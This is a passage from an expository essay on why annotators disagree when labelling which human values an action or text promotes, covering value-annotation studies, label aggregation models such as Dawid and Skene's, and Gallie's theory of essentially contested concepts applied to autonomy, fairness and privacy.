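| Hiring the immigrant (equality and justice) | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
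| Sharing the ride (personal security) | 0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Taking the course (following rules) | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The same reversal appears for the ride and the course as for the hiring decision, though the slopes are smaller. Participants' stated intentions followed the same pattern, except that security made almost no difference to whether they said they would ride with the careful driver.

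In the neutral version, the researchers tried to leave the value out, but participants who cared about security were as wary of a driver they knew little about as of the one who seemed to have been partying. Participants apparently relied on what they already believed about strangers. Annotators probably do the same when an item leaves out something they need to know.

The effects were reliable but modest, and most of the variation in people's attitudes had other causes. The researchers measured the effects with partial eta squared, which here is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in attitudes that depends on the combination of value and description. It was 0.054 for the hiring vignette, 0.019 for the ride and 0.010 for the course, and almost the same for intentions. Ponizovskiy and colleagues call the first two effects large and the third medium, but by the usual convention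 (0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large), the first is nearly medium and the other two are small.

The course vignette also shows that a question about a value can easily fail to measure the relevant belief. To check that the descriptions had worked, the researchers asked how "disciplined and organized" it would be to take the course. Participants who read about the challenging instructor still gave it an average of 5.16 out of 7, yet those who valued following rules liked this version slightly less. The question probably did not measure whether the course served conformity, because a course can be well organised and still encourage students to argue with the teacher.

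### How much of the disagreement is about facts

Ponizovskiy's dissertation, *Value-Instantiating beliefs*, treats these beliefs as views about consequences. Evidence could settle many disagreements about consequences, such as whether a vaccine protects people. But Ponizovskiy and colleagues also give the example of the belief that "eating meat is murder". Two people can know exactly what happens to the animal and still disagree about whether eating meat is murder.

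Ponizovskiy and colleagues stress this second kind. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, such as the height of Everest, and institutional facts, which hold only because people agree on them, such as certain pieces of paper being money. They argue that an action can acquire its meaning for a value through the same kind of agreement, and that their vignettes changed this meaning without changing the behaviour itself. This is hard to accept for the ride, because a driver who has been partying is more dangerous whatever people agree security means.

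Participants' ratings, collected as a check, give a rough estimate of how much the supplied facts affected their judgments. The description people read explained 53% of the variation in how just they thought hiring the applicant would be, 32% of the variation in how safe they thought the ride was, and 13% of the variation in how disciplined they thought the course was. The rest was variation among people who had read the same description.

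These remainders do not measure disagreement about what the values mean, because some participants give higher numbers than others and some were probably careless. People who read the same text can also guess differently about what it leaves out, such as whether the harassment accusation against the applicant was true. And if the descriptions had differed more sharply, they would have explained more of the variation. Still, the ratings suggest that the ten annotators could easily choose different labels even if they all read the same account of the robot's call and agreed on what autonomy means.

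### Values defined for one setting

Researchers can also leave less room for different readings by building a list of values for one setting. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, developed a method for this called Axies, which starts from opinions that people have written about a policy. Their trial used opinions from Dutch public consultations, about 59,000 on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and about 3,200 on a municipality's energy policy. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness was a bigger killer than the virus.

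In the first stage, each annotator works alone, reading opinions and writing down the values behind them, with keywords. Software saves time by choosing opinions unlike those the group has already read. In the second stage, three annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they discuss whether to merge, reword or keep both. Finally, for each value, they write a sentence describing what someone who holds it wants in this setting.

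Two groups of three researchers listed values for both topics, Covid and energy. Their lists differed, although both Covid lists included autonomy. One group had "nuclear family" where the other had "acceptance of misbehavior". For energy, one group's value of fairness corresponded to two values in the other's list, equal opportunities and regional benefits. Those two values could easily favour different policies, since a wind farm whose profits stay in the region may do nothing for people elsewhere.

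To compare the lists, Liscio and colleagues had 72 crowdworkers label 100 opinions on each topic with the listed values and Schwartz's ten values. Every value in one group's list was applied to at least some of the same opinions as a value in the other group's list for that topic. This is a weak test of consistency because one shared opinion is enough to pass it.

The crowdworkers agreed significantly more on the Axies values than on Schwartz's. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was low for all the lists, but many Axies values reached "fair" and a few "substantial", while only two of Schwartz's reached "fair". This is evidence about texts rather than actions, though the texts give people's reasons for wanting a government to act. Crowdworkers had rated Schwartz's values as clearer than the energy values, but a general word like "security" can seem clear to several people who apply it differently.

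Part of the gain may come from settling a value's meaning in advance. Liscio and colleagues point out that privacy can mean being left alone or controlling one's information, and that a list for social media can use the second meaning. Annotators who use that list will probably agree more, but anyone who meant the first can no longer use the word "privacy" for it. All six people who drew up the lists were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. Liscio and colleagues also warn that a list based on residents' opinions about Covid may not capture the values of health workers.

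### What residents and staff mean by a value

In *Welzijn.AI* (2025), researchers designing a conversational system for elderly care gave carers and a developer an imaginary budget to spend on possible features. The researchers had already decided which values each feature served, and they counted a robust, portable design as serving autonomy and independent living. The professional caregiver spent nothing on it, while both informal caregivers spent much more. The professional may care less about autonomy in this product, or may doubt that portability has much to do with autonomy. The spending doesn't show which, because the researchers didn't ask participants to link features to values themselves.

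Participants in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) discussed what autonomy means while reviewing a list of values for social robots. One defined it as the capacity to make decisions independently and rationally, and wanted manipulation to count as a threat to it. Another separated rational decision-making from agency, which he described as having options and being able to act on them. The care robot's call to the family might leave the woman's options unchanged, since she can still refuse the medicine, but put pressure on her that makes her decision less independent.

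In the nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied, people applied the word "privacy" to quite different things the robot might do. The card for privacy defined it as a legally protected, personal living environment. One resident was content for the robot to knock, come in and explain why it was there, while another said it must not enter without permission. All three relatives objected to the robot having information about the resident's family, which was partly a concern for their own privacy. One bystander did not mind the robot knowing what she had told it, but would have minded if someone else had told it the same thing.

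The differences over trust most resemble the case of the skipped medicine. One resident, pointing to the card for trust, said he was convinced that anything he told the robot would stay confidential. Caregivers and therapists connected trust with the robot keeping them informed. Caregivers wanted to hear when a resident was unwell, and therapists wanted to hear when a resident refused to come. The caregivers generally accepted that conversations should be confidential, except about a resident's physical and psychological condition. If the robot tells staff that a resident said she felt too low for therapy, they may trust it more and she may trust it less.

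Zhong and Schmiedel present telling staff about a refusal as a compromise that serves care without fully overriding the resident's autonomy, but they also warn that residents may feel watched if the robot reports on their condition without their consent, which could erode their autonomy. With only five residents and three relatives, the interviews cannot show how common any of these views is. The researchers also did not ask residents and staff to judge the same report, so how much the two groups would disagree about it is unknown.

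## The view that disagreement is error

Many researchers who collect value labels treat disagreement as a fault in the labels. On this view, every item has one correct label, the ground truth, and anyone who gives a different label has made an error. Researchers can define a word like "autonomy" for their own labelling scheme, so annotators can misapply the definition even if the word has no single true meaning in ordinary speech.

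### Definitions and the people who misapply them

The view is most convincing where a definition gives a rule that anyone can check. Touché publishes definitions of its 19 values, with rules for telling similar ones apart. Personal security concerns the safety of oneself, one's family or one's friends, while societal security concerns a whole society or a group within it, such as women or parents. An annotator who reads about women's safety on night buses and chooses personal security has therefore made a mistake, although the choice would look sensible to someone who hadn't read the rule. Similarly, a sentence that mentions a budget expresses power over resources only if the money is an important part of the reasoning. A tired annotator who skims for keywords will often miss this.

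The definition of personal security also includes being healthy. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) compared the labels that experts and ChatGPT-4 gave to posts on VKontakte, a Russian social network. The experts placed posts such as "I really, really, really want to be healthy" under security or neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. ChatGPT-4 tended to label them as openness to change, apparently because it treated them as posts about fitness or self-improvement. The experts' labels fit the published definition better.

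Untrained people make similar mistakes. In an earlier study of the same network, Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023) asked three experts and 304 crowdworkers whether posts expressed any value. The crowdworkers missed about 35% of the posts that most of the experts said expressed a value, and were especially likely to miss posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life. They may have been using the everyday sense of "value", which doesn't obviously cover having a good time, whereas Schwartz's list includes hedonism. If so, they overlooked part of his scheme rather than disagreeing with it about what hedonism is.

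Researchers also have a practical reason to insist on one meaning. Suppose Greek annotators label calls for law and order as security, and Dutch annotators label them as conformity. A comparison of Greek and Dutch party manifestos would then partly reflect differences between the annotators, and readers could not separate these from differences between the parties' values.

### Why voting helps

If every item has a correct label, several fallible annotators can find it more reliably than one. Suppose the choice is between "promotes" and "demotes", and each of five annotators independently has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

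10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84

The vote is right 84% of the time, more often than any of the five voters. With 25 such annotators it is right 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires, among other conditions, that the annotators be right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and adding more votes would lower that further.

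The annotators' errors must also be independent. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states the usual assumption that once we know an item's true label, we can learn nothing more about one annotator's answer from another's. This assumption often fails in practice because a hard item misleads many people at once. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), mention a project in which annotators marked names in texts and tended to miss the same difficult ones. In the extreme case, where all five annotators go wrong on the same 30% of items, their vote is right 70% of the time, which is no better than one annotator alone.

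In the VKontakte study, ChatGPT-3.5 came close to this extreme. It labelled each post three times, and its three answers agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95). But a majority of the experts agreed with it on only 56% of the posts it labelled value-expressive. It often mislabelled advertising and stock inspirational phrases as expressions of a value, and it repeated the mistake when asked again.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

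A plain vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to address this problem in medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows which is true. Their model estimates how often each doctor errs without knowing the true answers.

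*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes the model as having three unknowns: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and an error matrix for each annotator. The error matrix gives the probability that the annotator will choose each label when a given category is the true one. A common way to estimate all three starts with the majority's answers as a first guess at the true categories. The program uses this guess to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

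An example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows how the model can overturn a vote. Category 1 is correct for 20% of items and category 2 for the other 80%. Three annotators label an item, and the first two answer "1" while the third answers "2".

| Annotator | Says "1" when 1 is true | Says "1" when 2 is true | Answer for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | 1 |
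| Third | 90% | 20% | 2 |

For each category, the model multiplies how common it is by the probability of getting these three answers if it is the true one:

Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The first number is 11% of the total, so the model gives category 1 a probability of 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. The probability is low because the first two annotators often choose 1 when it is wrong, and the third would probably have chosen 1 if it were right.

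Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word sense, which is the dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. They collected labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence, for less than half the cost of the usual approach with trained annotators. The model estimated most of the labels with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Low agreement between two people therefore doesn't by itself prove that an item has no right answer.

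But the model estimates each annotator's reliability only from how well the annotators' answers agree. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". The model also assumes that each item has one true category. Pullin and colleagues say their software estimates this category "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but the software cannot check whether it is.

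### When annotators hold different conceptions

The care robot's ten annotators had no trouble applying their own ideas of autonomy. Suppose the wider population splits as they did, with 60% taking autonomy to mean being left to decide and 40% taking it to mean being able to keep living one's own life. Suppose also that everyone applies their own conception correctly. The table compares this case with the one in which annotators simply make mistakes.

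| Number of annotators | Chance that the majority is correct, if each is right 70% of the time | Chance that the majority answers "demotes", if 60% of people hold the first conception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The values in both columns rise, so a researcher who sees only the labels could easily mistake the second case for the first. In the second case, adding annotators shows more reliably which conception is more popular, but it doesn't make the label "demotes" any more correct for the 40% who mean something else by autonomy.

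Reliability weights don't solve this problem. Suppose the ten annotators label 100 of the robot's actions. In 50 of them, the robot lets the woman choose something for herself, and all ten annotators say that this promotes her autonomy. In the other 50, the robot reports something to her family, and the same four annotators say "promotes" each time while the other six disagree. The four have therefore answered "promotes" for all 100 actions. Starting from the majority's answers, Dawid and Skene's model will estimate that these four say "promotes" whatever the truth is. Passonneau and Carpenter show that an annotator like this has no influence on the model's labels. That is right for someone who gives the same answer without considering the question, but here it discards the four's considered view of autonomy, and the six decide every label about the family with near certainty.

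Someone who holds the error view can reply that the scheme should have defined autonomy. If the guide defines it as being left to decide, the four are wrong about the guide, and training can correct them. This is a good reply, and it implies that people who learn a detailed scheme thoroughly should come to agree.

### Sixty-six experts and one guide

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the fullest attempt to reach one label per item. The project produced the data for Touché's competition. Its 66 annotators, all with research experience in values, labelled 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages. The items are texts, so the labels record what a passage expresses. Annotators highlighted the words that expressed a value, chose one or more of Schwartz's 19 values, and marked each as attained, constrained or undecided.

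The annotators first studied a long guide and practised on flashcards, each showing a sentence with some candidate values. The cards came in four levels of difficulty, and the English set had 238. Then everyone labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and compared results within their language group. During the year of labelling, the leaders of the nine language groups met the core team every week to settle hard cases, and the team added the decisions to the guide. Each language group also met separately every two weeks.

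Some of the rules were meant to produce agreement. Annotators had to prefer the value that the words expressed most directly and, in ambiguous cases, look for a single dominant one. They trained on flashcards of sentences, and if the team of experts could not agree on the answer to a card, it rewrote or dropped the card.

Most texts (82%) had two annotators, so a vote could not settle their disagreements. Instead, 21 experienced researchers, called curators, settled them using the guide and earlier decisions. A curator could choose one of the labels, change which words a label covered, or delete it. Fifteen of the curators also worked as annotators, but someone else reviewed their labels.

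The agreement figures come from before curation.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha for the ten basic values | Alpha for the 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
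| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.667. The project as a whole fell short of this on both lists, and only the Greek and French groups reached it on the shorter one. Merging the 19 values into ten raised the overall alpha by just 0.06, so confusion between subdivisions of the same basic value, such as personal and societal security, explains only a small part of the disagreement. The German and Greek groups had the same training but very different results. Their texts differed as well as their members, and Scharfbillig and colleagues don't isolate a cause.

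One published disagreement concerns a plan to let American states drop part of the test for school bus drivers. According to the passage, the plan would provide more qualified drivers to get children to school safely. One annotator labelled the passage as universalism (concern for all people) and the other as societal security. Under Touché's rule for this pair of values, societal security is about averting danger and preserving stability, while universalism is about protecting people, especially vulnerable ones, out of empathy or a sense of justice. But the passage doesn't show which motive lies behind the argument, so two experts who know the rule can still choose different labels.

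The alphas also leave out one kind of disagreement. The team compared two annotators' labels only where their highlighted passages shared at least half of their words, so if one annotator marked a sentence as tradition and the other marked nothing there, the difference did not count. The alphas therefore measure how well annotators agreed on *which* value a passage expressed when both had found a value in roughly the same words. They don't measure how often annotators agreed that a value was there, or cover the choice between attained and constrained, the part of the scheme closest to promoting and demoting.

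Scharfbillig and colleagues also report that each group's alpha stayed fairly stable throughout the project. If disagreement were error, we would expect alpha to rise as the guide grew and the groups met to discuss hard cases. But the initial training may already have removed most of the errors that training can remove. We can't tell how much it achieved without a group of untrained annotators labelling the same texts.

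### What expertise adds

Scharfbillig and colleagues, citing Milkova and colleagues, acknowledge that experts typically agree only slightly more than other annotators, by about 0.10 in alpha. In the cited study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.53 among experts and 0.44 among crowdworkers, according to a later summary by Milkova and Rudnev. Both groups were deciding whether a post expressed any value, a question the ValuesML alphas omit, so the comparison can't show whether experts agree more than crowdworkers about which value is present.

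Experts can disagree a great deal about whether a post expresses a value. When Milkova and Rudnev asked three experts whether posts expressed each of the ten values, with 200 posts per value, kappa averaged only 0.30, ranging from 0.09 for conformity to 0.53 for hedonism. Three other experts then labelled 1,000 different posts and could assign several values to each. Their kappa averaged 0.49 across the ten values, which is the figure comparable to the 0.30, and was 0.60 overall. The difference of 0.19 between the two averages was about twice the difference between experts and crowdworkers in the earlier study (0.09). The format of the task may not be the only reason for the difference between rounds, since the posts and experts also changed.

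Scharfbillig and colleagues have a reason to use experts besides the small gain in agreement. They want labels that match Schwartz's definition of each value, and agreement alone doesn't guarantee this. Everyone in a crowd could agree that enjoying life isn't a value, even though it is one in Schwartz's theory. Labels from people who know the theory are therefore useful to a psychologist who wants to test it on political texts, even if those people don't agree much more often than a crowd does.

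### The case for curation

Scharfbillig and colleagues only partly treat disagreement as error. They write that it is partly a sign of how much interpretation the task requires, and they call their labels approximations guided by a theory, not definitive classifications. They defend curation as a way to make labels comparable across nine languages. They argue that curators did not rely on personal judgement alone, because curators had to follow the guide and earlier decisions and could refer difficult cases to the whole team. As a further check, the team used English translations to find similar passages with different labels in different languages, and the leaders of the language groups reviewed these passages together.

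They also offer evidence that the finished labels are sensible. Values that the theory treats as opposed, such as conformity and stimulation, rarely occur in the same sentence. Software trained on the labels found the most tradition in the manifestos of conservative parties and the most concern for nature in those of ecological parties. The annotators' own values were only weakly related to the labels they gave, which makes it less likely that they were projecting their priorities onto the texts.

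This evidence supports using the labels to compare large groups of texts, where many errors cancel out. It gives weaker support for relying on any single label. If the curators had consistently preferred one reasonable reading of security to another, conservative parties could still have come out as the most traditional. Two annotators with the same priorities can also have different ideas of what security requires, so the weak link with personal values doesn't show that the annotators understood security in the same way. Scharfbillig and colleagues warn that curation may introduce its own bias by favouring consistent interpretations over the variety among annotators.

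Some of the consistency comes from conventions that could have been different. For example, the guide told annotators to prefer "attained" when the direction was ambiguous, which probably helps explain why most values in the dataset appear more often as attained than constrained. A convention like this makes labels easier to compare, as long as everyone who uses the data knows about it.

A curator could settle the care robot's case in the same way, by ruling that telling the family works against self-direction of action, Schwartz's nearest equivalent to autonomy. All ten annotators could then give the next such case the same label. The four who had answered "promotes" would know what the word means in the guide, but they would have no new reason to think the guide is right about what autonomy is.

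## The view that values are essentially contested concepts

The word "autonomy" may have more than one reasonable use, and people may keep disputing which is best. If so, the four annotators who think the robot's call promoted autonomy may not have made an error that a better guide could correct. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced this idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) by comparing two disputes about a picture. If one person calls it an oil painting and another says it is tempera, they agree on what the words mean, and one of them is wrong about the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may know everything about the paint and still differ over what a work of art is.

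### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie starts with an invented sport, something like skittles, in which each team has its own style. One relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. There are no points, judges or seasons. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters say that theirs does. At any moment everyone can see which team has the most supporters, but supporters of the other teams don't take this as proof that it plays best.

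He draws seven conditions from this example and tests them on real concepts, including democracy.

| Condition | What it requires | Gallie's view of democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appraisive | Using the word credits something with a valued achievement. | "Is it democratic?" has become the main question about any major policy, apart from efficiency and security. |
| 2. Internally complex | The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole. | The parts include the majority's power to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and citizens' continuous participation. |
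| 3. Variously describable | People can rank the parts in different orders without absurdity. | Any of these parts can come first. |
| 4. Open | The achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict. | Democratic targets rise and fall with what is politically possible. |
| 5. Used against rival uses | Each party knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria. | Rival movements claim the word against one another. |
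| 6. Shared exemplar | All parties trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept. | They look back to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, such as the French Revolution. |
| 7. Useful competition | The rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or develop the original achievement. | Gallie leaves this open, because the rivalry may only inflame conflict. |

Conditions 1 to 5 define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the other two to separate such concepts from words that merely confuse people.

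Gallie thinks the idea of a Christian life best fits his account of essentially contested concepts, since rival churches all follow the same exemplar. Art fits less neatly because it has had several independent traditions, though critics do disagree over whether to stress the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition or the communication between artist and audience. Social justice has only two main descriptions. In one, people get what they have earned, and in the other, everyone who cooperates gets what a worthwhile life requires. Gallie finds both in ordinary morality, as when parents encourage a child first to show what she can do and then to help the family.

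### Why a dispute without an end can be reasonable

Gallie argues that supporters are doing more than cheering, even if no principle can show which team plays best. He imagines a supporter who follows the team that bowls for direction but has some sympathy with the team that bowls for speed. One day the speed team plays so well that she sees more fully what speed contributes to the game, and she changes sides. Her change of mind is reasonable given what she already valued. The direction team's committed supporters don't change sides, but they too are unsettled by the performance and want their own team to respond to it, so it counts as evidence even for people it does not convert.

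The care robot's annotators could argue the same way. Suppose one of the four describes a man whose nurses respected every refusal of medicine, until he had a stroke and moved to a home where the staff decide when he gets up. The six may keep their label but admit that the story counts against it. An annotator who was already unsure may change her label, even though she has learned nothing new about the robot's call.

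Gallie accepts that people's backgrounds help to explain why one part of democracy appeals to them more than another, and that no argument justifies these basic differences in attitude. He denies only that reasoning must be able to bring everyone to agreement. That standard suits science, where researchers share methods for choosing between hypotheses, but he thinks it doesn't suit politics, art or religion. His argument shows that people on both sides can be reasonable, but it doesn't show that they are equally right. Each side still believes that its own use of the word is best.

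### Concepts and conceptions

Later philosophers distinguished the concept that the parties to a dispute share from their conceptions of it, which are particular accounts of what it requires. John Rawls (1971) drew this distinction for justice, Ronald Dworkin (1972) for fairness and Steven Lukes (1974) for power. For Rawls, people with different conceptions of justice can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons, while disagreeing about which distinctions are arbitrary.

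Dworkin imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never thought of. If one of them convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that the instruction covered it all along. He has appealed to the concept of fairness and left the children to work out a conception of it. He could instead have told them to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. He would then have given them a conception, which they could have followed without asking themselves what was fair.

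### Fairness

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses Gallie's idea to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists led by Julia Angwin showed that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because equal shares of the high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

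Both sides can be right about the numbers, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Have a high-risk score | 50 | 20 |
| Have a high-risk score and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

This program is fair by Northpointe's standard. It is unfair by Angwin's because, among people who will not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to have a high score. The program could raise group B's rate from 5% to 20% by giving high scores to 12 more of its members who will not reoffend. But then only half of group B's high scorers would reoffend, so the program would fail Northpointe's standard. Several papers prove that a program like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when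 the groups reoffend at different rates.

Two annotators could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether using the program promotes fairness. That disagreement would be about an action, but the COMPAS dispute does not show how common such disagreement is, because nobody was collecting labels. Jacobs and Wallach call the dispute a debate about values and object that its mathematical form hides the choice from the people it affects most. They contrast it with questions about how well a program measures what it is meant to measure. For instance, COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Angwin and Northpointe would still disagree if these errors were fixed and the records showed exactly who reoffended.

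Jacobs and Wallach apply a looser test than Gallie's, calling a concept essentially contested if people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. But fairness also meets most of Gallie's conditions. Calling a procedure fair is praise, fairness has parts that people rank differently, and each side in the COMPAS dispute understood the other's standard. The dispute was also productive, since it led to the proofs that the standards conflict. A shared exemplar is harder to find. "Treat like cases alike" is a principle rather than an example, and everyone can accept it because it leaves open which cases are alike.

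### Privacy

Mulligan, Koopman and Doty applied Gallie's conditions to privacy in *Privacy Is an Essentially Contested Concept* (2016). Openness is the condition that privacy meets most clearly. Nineteenth-century American lawyers wrote about a right to be let alone. When organisations began to keep large files of personal data, people argued over the meaning of "privacy" and extended it to data protection, rather than dropping the word as out of date. Mulligan has described this contestability as a source of value and power that should be preserved. She and her co-authors therefore offer designers a scheme for separating the different things at stake when people in a dispute appeal to privacy, rather than a single definition.

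In *Privacy*, O'Hara (2018) doubts that privacy fits Gallie's account, because people mostly agree about whether someone has privacy and disagree about whether that is good. Prisoners in solitary confinement, for example, have a kind of privacy that few would want. O'Hara also imagines a country that publishes everyone's tax returns except those of some well-connected people. The country could correct this wrong either by publishing those returns too or by publishing none. By contrast, if it treated some people justly and others unjustly, nobody would suggest correcting that by treating everyone unjustly. He concludes that privacy lacks the built-in approval that justice has, so it fits condition 1 poorly.

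If O'Hara is right, annotators should often agree that an action reduces privacy, even when they disagree about whether to allow it. The two nursing-home residents' disagreement about whether the robot could enter their rooms is consistent with this view, since perhaps both thought its entry reduced their privacy but only one minded.

But people who develop technology for older people also use the word "privacy" for different things. *Lost in translation?*, a study of AI for assisted living, sorts developers' ideas of privacy into three dimensions taken from the philosopher Beate Rössler. *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care* explains these as control over access to places, to one's decisions and personal life, and to information about oneself. The care robot's call to the family reduces the woman's control over information about herself but not over her rooms.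 Annotators who think of different dimensions could disagree about whether the call affects privacy at all, even if they care about privacy equally.

O'Hara accepts that privacy takes many forms and treats it as a family resemblance concept, like "game", whose instances resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no single feature. Solove (2026) defends a similar view against scholars who look for an essence of privacy, and argues that the choice between these views can decide whether the law protects privacy at all. Koops and Galič, in *Unity in Privacy Diversity*, find close resemblances among definitions that look very different. If they are right, annotators with different definitions should still agree about many cases.

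### Personal security

Personal security fits Gallie's conditions less well than fairness does. It has parts that people can rank differently, such as safety and health, and it is open to revision as fairly new threats such as online identity theft emerge. But unlike with fairness, people seldom defend one account of it against another. When two people disagree about whether it is safe to share a ride with a stranger, they usually disagree about how dangerous the driver is, and better information could settle the matter. It is also hard to name an exemplar of personal security that everyone follows, or to see how a contest between definitions would make anyone safer.

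People can still have rival conceptions of security. A woman who feels safe living alone and a son who counts her falls may mean different things by it. Gallie says that none of his own examples meets his conditions perfectly, so a concept can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. Autonomy seems closer to fairness than security does, because it is usually a term of praise, people rank its parts differently, and both sides of the disagreement would claim the word.

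### What a definition does to the labels

A labelling guide can give either of the two kinds of instruction in Dworkin's example. If annotators must judge whether an action promotes privacy without being given a definition, the guide appeals to the concept, and their different conceptions will affect their labels. If the guide defines privacy, it lays down a conception. Suppose one guide defines privacy as control over information about oneself, and another as control over who enters one's home. All ten annotators would probably say that the robot's call demotes the woman's privacy under the first definition and answer "no effect" under the second, so agreement would be perfect with each guide even though the labels differ.

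Agreement of this kind shows that the definition is clear and that the annotators followed it, but they may not think it is a good account of privacy. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about height. Before measuring people, a researcher has to decide whether shoes count, and for someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height. If researchers all measure people in shoes, their results can agree to the millimetre. In measurement theory, those results are *reliable* (repeatable) but not *valid* as measurements of barefoot height.

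Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to say which understanding of a contested value they have chosen, rather than to stop measuring such values. But *Repacking ‘Privacy’ for a Networked World* found that about 72% of the privacy-related papers in its sample offered no conception of privacy.

A definition can also fail to settle the matter if it contains a contested word. O'Hara's example is a well-known definition of privacy as freedom from "unreasonable constraints" on constructing one's own identity. A social network's staff may think their use of people's data is reasonable, and so deny that anyone has lost privacy. O'Hara prefers a neutral definition, such as the dictionary's "avoidance of publicity", because both sides can then agree that someone has lost privacy and argue about whether the loss is acceptable. Such a definition would help a labelling scheme separate what an action promotes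 from how much the value matters. A neutral definition of fairness is hard to imagine, though, because people who call a distribution fair are usually approving of it.

### Objections to Gallie's account

Gallie considers whether the parties are using one word for two concepts. The speed team and the direction team may be good at different things, and if so, they should hold two contests. He replies that the teams share a game if they all learned it from the same earlier players, accept those players' way as the right way to play, and each claim to continue it. He still thinks it fair to ask people whether they have the same achievement in mind.

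Researchers could test whether annotators are using one concept of autonomy or two by giving them two labels, "left to decide" and "able to go on living one's own life". If the six and the four both use these labels and have nothing left to dispute, they were using two concepts. Draper and Sorell treat independence as a separate value, which might resolve the dispute in the same way. If the four insist that a robot which only leaves the woman to decide has not respected her autonomy, the two groups still disagree about what autonomy requires.

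This defence relies heavily on the shared exemplar, which is the most doubtful of the seven conditions. Gallie has to stretch it to fit art, and for democracy he allows several independent traditions, provided they are similar enough. Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article on the right to be let alone is a possible exemplar for privacy, but O'Hara points out that they took the meaning of privacy for granted and looked for ways in which American law protected it. A defender of Gallie can replace the exemplar with a set of clear cases that everyone accepts. Dworkin describes a group who do this, using standard cases of unfairness as benchmarks for harder ones. This weaker requirement suits autonomy, since the six and the four would agree that locking a healthy adult in her room reduces her autonomy. But it also makes a contested concept harder to tell from a confused one, because people who use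 a word in two senses may agree about some cases by luck.

A long dispute may also end. Few people would now call a country democratic if it barred women from voting, though many once did. Gallie's best reply is that these concepts are open, so new circumstances can always reveal strengths in a conception that seemed defeated. This is a good reason not to expect a final settlement, but it does not prove that one is impossible. His account also allows people to settle parts of a dispute while continuing the rest. A labelling scheme can record the settled parts with a single label.

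People who disagree about a concept still agree on many labels. In one of Gallie's examples, someone calls a man a good husband, and another person replies that he was certainly faithful, sober and hard-working, "BUT". The two speakers agree about much of what makes a good husband. People with rival conceptions can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When the robot lets the woman choose her own lunch, the six will say that it leaves the decision to her, and the four will say that it helps her go on living her own life.

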